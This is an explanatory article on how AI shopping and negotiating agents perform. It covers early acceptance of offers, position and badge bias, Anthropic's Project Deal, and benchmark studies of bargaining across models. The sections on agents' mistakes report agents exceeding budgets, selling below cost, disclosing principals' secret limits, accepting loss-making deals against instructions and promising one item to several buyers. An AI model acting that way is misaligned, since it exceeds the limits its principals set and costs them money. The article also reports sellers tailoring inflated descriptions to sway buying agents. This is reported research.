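Suppose a customer's need is worth $20 to her, and three suitable offers arrive at prices of $12, $10 and $8, in that order.

| Offer accepted | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | $12 | $8 |
| Second | $10 | $10 |
| Third | $8 | $12 |

An agent that takes the first offer gains $8 for its customer, while one that waits for all three offers gains $12. The purchase looks successful either way, because the customer got what she asked for at a price well below what it was worth to her. She would notice the missing $4 only if she saw the later offers.

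This order is the worst for an impatient agent. If the offers arrive in random order, the first costs $10 on average, so taking it costs an average of $2 more than waiting. If all three offers cost $10, as they might have in Microsoft's test, waiting saves nothing.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The seller may withdraw the offer, another diner may take the table, or the customer may be hungry. Suppose the agent knows that the three prices are $8, $10 and $12, but not the order in which they will arrive. If the first offer is $12, the next is equally likely to be $10 or $8, so waiting for it saves $3 on average. The agent should wait unless it expects that its principal would pay more than that to avoid the delay. If the first offer is $8, the agent should accept it at once. A good agent therefore needs some idea of what other sellers charge. Microsoft's agents had some idea because they knew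 the average price.

An offer that doesn't meet the customer's needs is much worse than an expensive one. If the first restaurant charges $7 but has no outdoor seating, the formula gives 20 × 0 − 7, a loss of $7. Taking it instead of the suitable $8 offer leaves the customer $19 worse off. Such mistakes may be why longer lists hurt customers so much, since most of the losses in the table above look too large to come from price differences alone.

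*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (July 2026) describes a selling agent that had to choose among several buyers with different offers. The buyers all opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, which hid how much each could pay. An agent without special training pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and ignored the others. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, while one of the others could pay $40.11. The untrained agent also settled for $19.00, 25 cents above its cost. An agent trained on negotiations, with rewards for the outcome, tested all the buyers with a high asking price and sold for $32.50. The untrained agent fixed on the best *opening* bid, which isn't quite the same as taking the first offer, but the results suggest that ending the search too early can be expensive and that training can correct this.

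An early offer can affect the price even when nobody accepts it. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents posted prices at which they would buy or sell, and others could accept those prices or post their own. The first offer varied widely from run to run. Agents on the same side of the market had to improve on it to trade, so it influenced their offers. Agents on the other side had no such reason to follow it, yet their opening offers clustered around it too. A fast seller might gain in the same way, by making a high price seem normal before its competitors quote theirs.

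### Why sellers would pay for speed

Suppose each of the three sellers spends $6 to serve the customer. If her agent takes the first offer, the $12 seller earns $6 and the $8 seller earns nothing. Cutting the price to $7 or using better ingredients wouldn't help the $8 seller, because the agent pays before its offer arrives. But if spending 50 cents per order on faster systems would get its offer in first, it could charge $12 and earn $5.50.

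If the agent waits for all the offers, the cheapest seller wins no matter when it replies. That seller earns $2 at a price of $8, and could earn nearly $4 by charging just under $10. Faster systems would only add to its costs. Sellers' incentive to improve their prices and quality therefore depends on whether the agent waits.

The first seller may be able to charge more than $12. Any price below $20 leaves the customer with some gain, so an agent that accepts every suitable offer with a positive gain would pay $19. An agent that knows the average price might refuse, but Microsoft didn't test how high a first offer could go before its agents began to wait. Gagan Bansal, who led the project, summed up the result in a talk for Microsoft as "Speed beats quality". The experiment supports the part about speed, but not the part about quality, because the published test doesn't establish that the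 offers differed in quality.

If the pattern holds for unequal offers, sellers would face an upgrade race like the one between bargaining agents. If all three bought faster systems, still only one could be first, and each would pay 50 cents more per order. A seller might also switch to a smaller model that replies sooner, or make an offer before checking whether a table outside is free. The customer would get her answer a few seconds earlier but would be more likely to be seated indoors.

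Making the first offer gives a seller an advantage only in that sale, and a slow seller can catch up by buying faster systems. Early sales might also bring good reviews that lead to more sales, but Microsoft's simulation couldn't show whether this happens because its agents didn't learn from earlier purchases. A later section discusses this possibility. A platform could remove much of the first seller's advantage by collecting offers for a fixed time before showing them to the buyer.

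### When all the offers are on one page

Most agents now shop in ordinary online stores, where products appear together, so sellers compete for a good place on the page rather than to reply first. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store to measure how much position and other features affect what agents buy. Each page showed eight products. The researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and which products had badges such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", so they could separate the effect of a badge from the quality of the product that carried it.

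The researchers analysed close to 4,000 choices by each of three AI models with a logit model, a standard method in consumer research. It gives every product a score based on its features and converts the scores into probabilities of being chosen. Adding *b* to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product that Claude would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, the odds become 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance.

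The table shows how the chance of being chosen changes for such a product under each model:

| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The same estimates show what each feature is worth in money. Claude's score for a product falls by 1.62 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its price. A seller with the badge can therefore multiply its price by e^(1.06 ÷ 1.62), or about 1.92, and still sell as often as it did without the badge. For example, it could raise the price of a $40 lamp to $77. With GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star offsets a 67% price increase.

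With two of the models, position was worth about as much to sellers as the badge. Moving from the second row to the first let a seller roughly double its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but raise it by only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The top left corner wasn't always the best spot. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner. Moving it to the middle of the top row increased its sales fivefold, while moving it to the top left corner gave only half that increase.

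Some of these preferences are sensible. A buyer who can't inspect a product should care about ratings, and discounting paid placement is reasonable too. All three models also preferred lower prices, and Allouah and colleagues found the strength of that preference broadly similar to that of human shoppers. But a product's position contained no information about it, because the researchers assigned positions at random. Position still affected the agents' choices when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, and telling the agents to ignore it made little difference. Telling them to prioritise price worked better, making them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained.

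GPT-4.1 responded strongly to position in this store but hardly at all to the order of search results in Microsoft's simulation. Microsoft's agents saw three businesses and could question each one before choosing, whereas the mock store showed eight products with fixed descriptions. A model's position bias can therefore vary between tasks, and a result from one kind of shop may not apply to another.

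Sellers can tailor their product descriptions to the way agents choose. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. About three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one for a phone cover raised its share by 23.6 points with Gemini. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports larger effects in a related task, in which agents chose between software tools. Adding several kinds of praise to a tool's description made two small models more likely to choose it, by 43 and 44 points. In experiments, inflated descriptions already help sellers, as the economics of listings would predict.

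### Do newer models choose better?

No one seems to have published a rerun of Microsoft's first-offer test with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether current agents still buy before the other offers arrive. More recent studies mostly show agents all their options at once, which tests for position bias but not for whether agents wait for more offers.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models showed little position bias, and less than humans, when they chose independently from a randomly ordered list. But Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues still found position effects that differed between models in their updated results for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, presented on a poster that features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As in the earlier results, sponsored tags lowered a product's chances of being chosen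 and platform endorsements raised them.

The largest of these comparisons, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, based on 179 real ones in New York City, and presented each choice in two orders. Five models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. All five were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A platform that controlled the order of listings could decide almost all of their bookings. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4, chose mainly based on the hotels themselves, although some slightly favored one position in the list.

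Models that read every option can still disagree about which one to buy. When choosing between two hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, averaged $393. Kireyev also calculated that, at a typical rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review score, GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano would pay $500 more. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability didn't predict whether a model favoured price or quality. None of these preferences is wrong in itself, since some travellers would happily pay $500 for a better hotel, but the user never chose them. Someone who switches from GPT-5.4 to Nano to save a few cents on computing may end up in a more expensive room.

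## How a more capable agent gets a better price

An agent that has found the right product may still have to negotiate the price, and the other side's agent may be better at negotiating. This difference in ability between the two sides' models, called the capability gap, can affect who gets most of the surplus. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with invented buyers and sellers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an exception, because its agents bargained over things that real people owned and wanted to sell.

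### A second-hand market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell for them for a week. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions.

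The market ran on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software gave the agents turns in random order. On its turn, an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary language. The employees couldn't step in, and agents didn't check with them before agreeing to anything. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People learned which market was real only after seeing the results of all four and answering a survey, and they then met to exchange the goods.

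People were assigned a model at random, so those with better goods were no more likely to get Opus. Some people also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models. However, nobody carried out the deals from the mixed markets, so the evidence about Haiku is based on people's real possessions and wishes, but not on completed sales.

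### What the stronger model was worth

The table shows Anthropic's main estimates of the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
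| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Only the first three results are statistically significant. The price effects are large for goods this cheap. The median item sold for $12, so an Opus seller's extra $2.68 was about 22% of the median price. The extra deals also matter, since people in the real market averaged only about five and a half deals each, counting purchases and sales.

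But these price estimates are imprecise. Judging by their p-values, the seller's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 cents to $5, and the buyer's from about 50 cents to $4.40. On 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus sellers got $3.64 more on average.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from bargaining. The price comparisons include only items that sold, and agents were not matched at random. Anthropic warns that the estimates may overstate the model's effect if Opus was better at finding eager buyers. The seller would get the extra money either way, but a better search for buyers can also increase the total surplus, which harder bargaining cannot do.

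Buyers paid the most when a Haiku agent bought from an Opus agent, an average of $24.18 compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 advantage Anthropic estimated for Opus buyers when it compared the same items. The two averages cover different goods, so the Haiku buyers may simply have bought more expensive ones.

The two extra deals per person are also hard to interpret. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent also wanted, the Opus user gains a deal and the Haiku user loses one, so giving everyone Opus might not get each person two more deals.

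### One bicycle, two prices

A broken folding bicycle shows what a better price means for each side. The same seller's agent sold it to the same buyer for $38 when it ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. Suppose, as with the desk chair, that the seller would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid $80, so the total surplus is $50 at either price:

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Seller's share of the surplus |
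|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $42 | $8 | 16% |
| $65 | $15 | $35 | 70% |

The price rises by 71%, but the seller's gain more than quadruples. A change in price can therefore cause a proportionally much larger change in what someone gains from a deal. In both sales, the buyer and seller are still better off than if they hadn't traded. With only one pair of sales to compare, the difference could be due to luck.

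The agents reached $65 in a very ordinary way. In the exchange that Anthropic published, where both sides used Opus, the seller's agent suggested about $75. The buyer's agent, which talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy because its user had asked it to, offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. When two agents split the difference like this, the price lands halfway between their first offers:

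price = (75 + 55) ÷ 2 = 65

If the seller's agent had opened at $95 and the rest of the negotiation had gone the same way, the price would have been $75. Each extra dollar on the opening price would have earned the seller another 50 cents, up to the point where the buyer lost interest.

Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for more than Haiku did. Opus asked $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The opening prices account for $20 of the $30 difference. The rest came from buyers bidding Opus's price up by $5 and Haiku lowering its own by $5. These are single examples, and Anthropic didn't test which tactics produced the average advantage.

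Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found an advantage of about $1, which was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether an item sold or how much a buyer paid. In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the tone of the instructions, though in other experiments the vendor or the instructions have sometimes mattered more than capability.

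### Why people didn't notice

The people with weaker agents gave no sign of feeling cheated. In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split like that could easily occur by chance if the model made no difference.

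This is partly because a bad bargain can look like a success, for example when an agent takes the first offer. A seller who gets $38 for her bicycle would notice the loss only if she knew the buyer might have paid $65.

Participants could compare their results across all four markets, because Anthropic showed them the outcomes. But each market gave them a different bundle of purchases and sales. Someone who got a book she had wanted for years might prefer that bundle even if her agent paid $3 too much for the book. Having Haiku as an agent would have lost a person about $2.50 a deal, or roughly $14 over five or six deals. An ordinary user would have even less information, since she would see only one result.

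The survey was also too small to show that people don't notice a difference. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Even if 70% of all such users preferred their Opus results, a survey of this size would fail to reach significance about half the time.

The fairness averages have another weakness. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", bad deals for Haiku buyers and Haiku sellers would cancel out, and the average could be 4 even if many deals were unfair. The evidence for undetected losses is therefore only suggestive. It consists of measurable price differences and a small survey that found no matching difference in how people felt.

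### How far the results apply

The participants were all volunteers who worked for the company that built the agents and knew they would be trading with colleagues. One told his agent that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", an instruction that a commercial seller is unlikely to give. Agents under commercial pressure might exploit a weaker opponent more thoroughly, or a firm might protect itself better than an employee selling unwanted belongings. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, and it compared only two models from one company.

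The ban on contact during the trading may have affected the size of the gap. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of seven negotiation games, reports that agents earned 13.7% more on average when a user took part. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. A consultation at the start, similar to Project Deal's interviews, produced a gain of 7.0%, about half the full effect. Haiku 4.5 gained the most from an active user, at 19.0%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which was not statistically significant. Letting people talk to their agents during the week might have helped the Haiku users catch up.

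The results also don't carry over to most online shopping, because most online purchases have fixed prices, as the trade publication Practical Ecommerce points out. They are more relevant to second-hand goods, cars, rents and contracts between companies. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) cites a second Anthropic pilot with employees, Project Swap, as further evidence that model quality affects prices.

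### Cars, houses and nine models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared more models, at much higher prices, in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller, and drew 50 at random for the tests. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost.

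The buyer's agent opened the conversation, and the two agents took turns for up to 30 rounds. After each round, GPT-4o judged whether the buyer had accepted the deal, rejected it or was still negotiating. The nine models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products at five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

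One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. Its buyers had these budgets:

| Budget level | Camry budget |
|---|---|
| 20% above retail | $32,394 |
| Retail | $26,995 |
| Halfway between retail and cost | $24,296 |
| Cost | $21,596 |
| 20% below cost | $17,277 |

The researchers measured bargaining skill by how large a discount from the retail price a model got as a buyer and how small a discount it gave as a seller. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest in both roles, followed by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. Bargaining skill closely tracked general ability, with a correlation of 0.93 (out of a maximum of 1) with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models also got better prices in both roles.

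But the seller that holds out for the best price doesn't always earn the most. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin per sale but closed few deals, and o3 also closed fewer than average. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it had good margins and sold often.

### Why the seller's model mattered more

When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model, but when it was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model. A similar imbalance appears when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger bargainer, takes GPT-3.5's place. This suggests the imbalance isn't specific to GPT-3.5, which may give every buyer a large discount.

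For that comparison, Zhu and colleagues used 39 negotiations that all seven pairings of models had completed successfully. The table gives the average discount for five of these pairings and applies it to the Camry to show what it would mean in dollars:

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Camry price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $25,346 | $3,750 |
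| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $25,624 | $4,028 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $26,188 | $4,592 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $23,953 | $2,357 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $22,311 | $715 |

A buyer who switched from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-3.5 would pay $842 more for the car. A seller who made the same switch would receive $3,035 less and lose about four-fifths of the profit.

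Across the 39 negotiations, buyers with weak agents paid about 1% to 2% more than buyers in the evenly matched pairing, and sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figure is the drop in what buyers paid, before subtracting the seller's costs, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The percentage loss in profit can be much larger, as the Camry example shows.

The imbalance may arise because bargaining starts from the posted retail price, so a buyer can gain only what the seller's agent concedes. Some sellers' agents concede little and others a lot, whichever buyer they face. In Project Deal, where private owners set their own asking prices and every agent could both buy and sell, the advantage was about the same for sellers ($2.68) and buyers ($2.45).

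These simulations are less realistic than Anthropic's market, because no one owned the goods or wanted them, and an AI model made up the sellers' costs. They also used models that are now old. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested newer models by having them run a simulated online business and bargain with suppliers, and it found that they still differ. An agent that accepted a supplier's opening quote would score 0.50 on the bargaining measure. The models scored between 0.596 (Kimi K2.6) and 0.811 (Claude Opus 4.7), so the best improved on the opening quote by about three times as much as the worst. However, all the models bargained against the same rule-based suppliers, so the benchmark doesn't show how a strong model would treat a weak one.

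A more capable model doesn't guarantee a better price for its user. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, while the far more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 and divided the gains more evenly.

### Losses from an agent's own mistakes

An agent can also lose its principal's money even when the other side has no skill. If the agent pays $85 for the bicycle that is worth $80 to the buyer, it should have walked away. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, treats it as a critical violation when an agent makes or accepts an offer that would leave its side worse off than no deal, and keeps such violations separate from ordinary bargaining performance.

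Zhu and colleagues found such violations by both buyers and sellers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of its negotiations and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.3% and 5.8%. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer ones exceeded the budget less than 3% of the time. No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, so all of Qwen2.5-7B's budget violations came from the three lower budgets, where its rate averaged nearly 20%.

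The lowest budget tested whether agents could recognise an impossible deal. The buyer had $17,277 and the Camry cost the seller $21,596, so any sale would break at least one side's limit, and a sale at $20,000 would break both. If the budget also equals the car's value to the buyer, a sale at any price destroys $4,319 of value.

When budgets were high, some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent had asked how much they could spend. The buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it readily. The seller's agent then used that figure as its starting point, and the buyer's agent agreed. All the models except DeepSeek's, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 overpaid at least occasionally.

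Agents with larger budgets bargained less, even when they didn't pay more than the retail price. They tended to accept the first price within budget, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the budget where agents bargained least than at the one where they bargained most. An agent that treats "up to $32,394" as permission to spend $26,000 stays within its limit, so a user who checks only for overspending won't notice the weak bargaining.

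Some buyers' agents, especially weak ones with low budgets, also kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated a final price, until the 30 rounds ran out. That wastes computing power and, in a real market, time the agent could have spent with another seller.

Models that bargained badly also tended to make more of these mistakes, but this correlation comes from only six models and could easily be due to chance. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* argues that training on human feedback makes models polite and agreeable, which leads them to concede too much and close deals for the sake of closing them. Training can also correct some of this behavior. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an untrained Qwen3 model sometimes offered more than its limit to force a deal, and penalizing offers above the limit during training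 helped keep it within budget.

### What one careless sentence can cost

Revealing its principal's limit also makes an agent easier to outbargain. Liu measured this in simulated negotiations over refunds, bills, rents and second-hand sales. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret captured 70% of the best available surplus on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent's share fell to zero, because the other side was programmed to offer exactly that limit and nothing better.

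The 17 AI models in the study revealed their principals' limits in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. In one case, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent, running on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The company's side offered $145, and they settled on that amount. Of all the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping secrets, staying within the principal's limit or asking for approval when required.

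These losses are close to a worst case because, as Liu notes, AI models often fail to exploit the other side's price limit even when they know it. For example, before the seller's agent had named a price for the bicycle, the buyer's agent said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent still asked for only about $75.

Newer models still make mistakes. In one version of a test in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), GPT-5.4 broke a limit on the size of its positions in 2% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 92%. Neither model broke it in the test's other two versions, so how often a model respects a limit depends heavily on the task. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a simulated second-hand market where accepting an offer didn't automatically reserve the item. With ordinary instructions, agents using each of the five models, including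 GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, which would leave their users with deals they couldn't honour.

Some of these mistakes are much easier to prevent than others. Liu tested a software check on one model's binding actions, such as accepting an offer, and it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements. But the check didn't cover the agent's messages, so the model kept revealing limits. A spending cap is similarly limited. It can block an $85 payment for a bicycle worth $80, but it can't detect whether an agent that paid $65 could have bought the bicycle for $38.

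## When the vendor or the instructions matter more than capability

A firm choosing a model to bargain for it can't rely on Project Deal alone, because Project Deal compared two models from the same company. It couldn't show whether a strong model from one vendor would outbargain an equally strong one from another. Liang and Xu tested this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. More capable models made better deals overall, but the vendor predicted more reliably which side got the money.

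### A negotiation with a known solution

In Liang and Xu's simulation, a manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and sells it to a shop, which resells each unit for $60. Their agents negotiate the size of the order and its total price. Only the shop knows whether its customers will want about 80 units or about 40, and the manufacturer considers the two equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither side earns anything if they don't reach a deal.

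When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. Demand varies a little, so the shop expects to sell about 76 of them, for $4,561. Making all 80 costs $2,400, which leaves a surplus of $2,161. If the shop pays $3,500 for the order, it gains $1,061 and the manufacturer gains $1,100. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units and the surplus is only $961.

A shop with high demand may therefore want to hide it, because a manufacturer that expects a small surplus will ask for less. But to make demand look low, the shop has to order fewer units than it could sell. In 2015 Feng and co-authors worked out how perfectly rational negotiators would play this game. Under Liang and Xu's settings, such negotiators would agree after 1.25 rounds on average and capture practically all of the surplus. The theory also predicts how they would divide the surplus, so Liang and Xu could compare the agents with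 an ideal as well as with each other.

They tested a flagship model, a mid-tier model and an older "baseline" model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the same model represented both sides. The rest of the 9,840 negotiations paired different models or changed the conditions, for instance by letting the agents exchange only numbers.

### What capability improved

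Nearly all the negotiations in the main set (98.9%) ended in agreement. This is how the three tiers did:

| Tier | Share of possible surplus | Deals that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |

The most striking difference is in loss-making deals, because the prompts told every agent to reject them. Among the three baseline models, GPT-4o-mini made such deals 36.2% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 2.9%. Gemini is the only one of the three that can reason before it answers, but the other two are also the oldest models in the study, so their age could be the cause. In about four-fifths of the loss-making deals that Liang and Xu classified, the shop's agent agreed to pay more than the shop could expect to earn. The shop's agent has the harder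 calculation because it has to estimate sales, while the manufacturer's agent only has to cover a known cost. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models.

Flagship models took more rounds, which is a drawback if delay makes a deal less valuable. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, captured 98.7% of the surplus but only 50.8% once Liang and Xu subtracted a penalty for each round of delay. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the baseline tier, did best by that measure, with 79.3%. A round between two agents takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this measure as a stress test. The penalty would be realistic if, for example, a manager had to approve every offer.

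### Which side got the money

When the same model represented both sides, the shop's share of the surplus averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. OpenAI's three models ranged only from 38% to 42%, but Alibaba's ranged from 53% for the baseline model to 91% for the flagship. With only three models per vendor, and such a wide range among Alibaba's, the vendor is only a rough explanation for the differences.

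These averages also don't show which model bargains best, because each model faced itself. Liang and Xu therefore ran another 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different vendors. The table combines these with the flagships' results against themselves and shows the shop's share of the surplus:

| Shop's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
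| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller. Every buyer got at least 23 percentage points more from it than from either of the other sellers. But it was also the best buyer, with the largest share against all three sellers. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer but a good seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest flagship against other vendors' models. A firm that both buys and sells would have done best with Gemini 3 Pro, while one that only buys would have done better with Qwen3-Max.

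No single ranking of capability can produce this pattern. Among one vendor's models, though, the stronger model got better terms. The manufacturer earned an average of $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and $680 when the models swapped roles. This agrees with Project Deal's results.

The results are harder to reconcile with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that bargaining skill closely followed general ability across three vendors. Their models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, a much wider gap in capability than exists between current flagships. Perhaps a large difference in capability outweighs everything else, while the outcome between models of similar strength depends on how each tends to bargain.

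Liang and Xu found some of these tendencies in the models' written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro made aggressive first offers, claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its production cost, which leaves most of the surplus to the buyer when the resale price is twice the cost. The differences between vendors persisted when the agents could send only numbers, so persuasive writing alone can't explain them. Nobody has traced them to a particular part of the models' training, and a new release could change them. The study didn't include Anthropic's models.

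### Why patience is worth money

One number in the prompt affected the split more than the choice of flagship did. It told the agent how patient its principal was.

Suppose a buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide $100. The buyer has a patience of 0.9, so a dollar one round later is worth 90 cents to it now. The seller has a patience of 0.4, so that dollar is worth 40 cents to it now. Both sides know both values. Let *b* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and *s* the seller's share when the seller proposes.

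If the seller rejects the buyer's offer, it can make its own offer in the next round and get *s*, which is worth only 0.4*s* to it now. The buyer therefore has to offer 0.4*s* and no more. By the same reasoning, the seller has to offer the buyer 0.9*b* when it is the seller's turn:

b = 100 − 0.4s

s = 100 − 0.9b

The solution is *b* = $93.75 and *s* = $15.63, so the patient buyer gets $93.75 if it goes first and $84.38 if the seller does. If they swap patience levels, the buyer gets only $15.63 when it goes first. If both have a patience of 0.9, whoever goes first gets $52.63. In theory, the other side accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. The impatient side gets less because it would lose more by refusing.

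The agents in Liang and Xu's main experiment responded to patience in the direction the theory predicts, but less strongly than it predicts. When the shop was patient (0.9) and the manufacturer impatient (0.4), the shop's agent got 70.9% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in theory. With the values reversed, the shop's agent got 40.2%, compared with about 13% in theory.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the shop's share, and capability for 8%. But the four factors in that calculation, which don't include the vendor, explain only about 15% of all the variation between deals, so patience explains about 14% of it. Liang and Xu also varied patience very widely, which gave it a good chance to matter. A firm that changed its agent's patience from 0.9 to 0.85 would probably see little difference.

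### Patience as a setting

A person's patience depends on their circumstances. A seller who is moving house on Friday is in a hurry to sell her desk chair, whatever she tells the buyer. An agent selling it for her is only as patient as its prompt makes it. Liang and Xu use "economic patience" for how much the principal loses by waiting and "strategic patience" for the patience value in the prompt, and point out that the principal can set strategic patience without changing economic patience.

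One number had such a large effect partly because Liang and Xu gave both agents both patience values as facts, along with the formula that turned delay into lost profit. The manufacturer's agent therefore had no reason to suspect that the shop was bluffing. In a real negotiation, the seller's agent usually wouldn't know how patient the buyer was and might not believe what the buyer's agent said about it.

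Liang and Xu also calculated whether a principal would gain by misstating its patience to its own agent. For sellers whose true patience was 0.9, the true value worked best on average with all nine models. Sellers whose true patience was 0.7 did better with seven of the nine models when the prompt said 0.9, as one would expect if looking patient helps.

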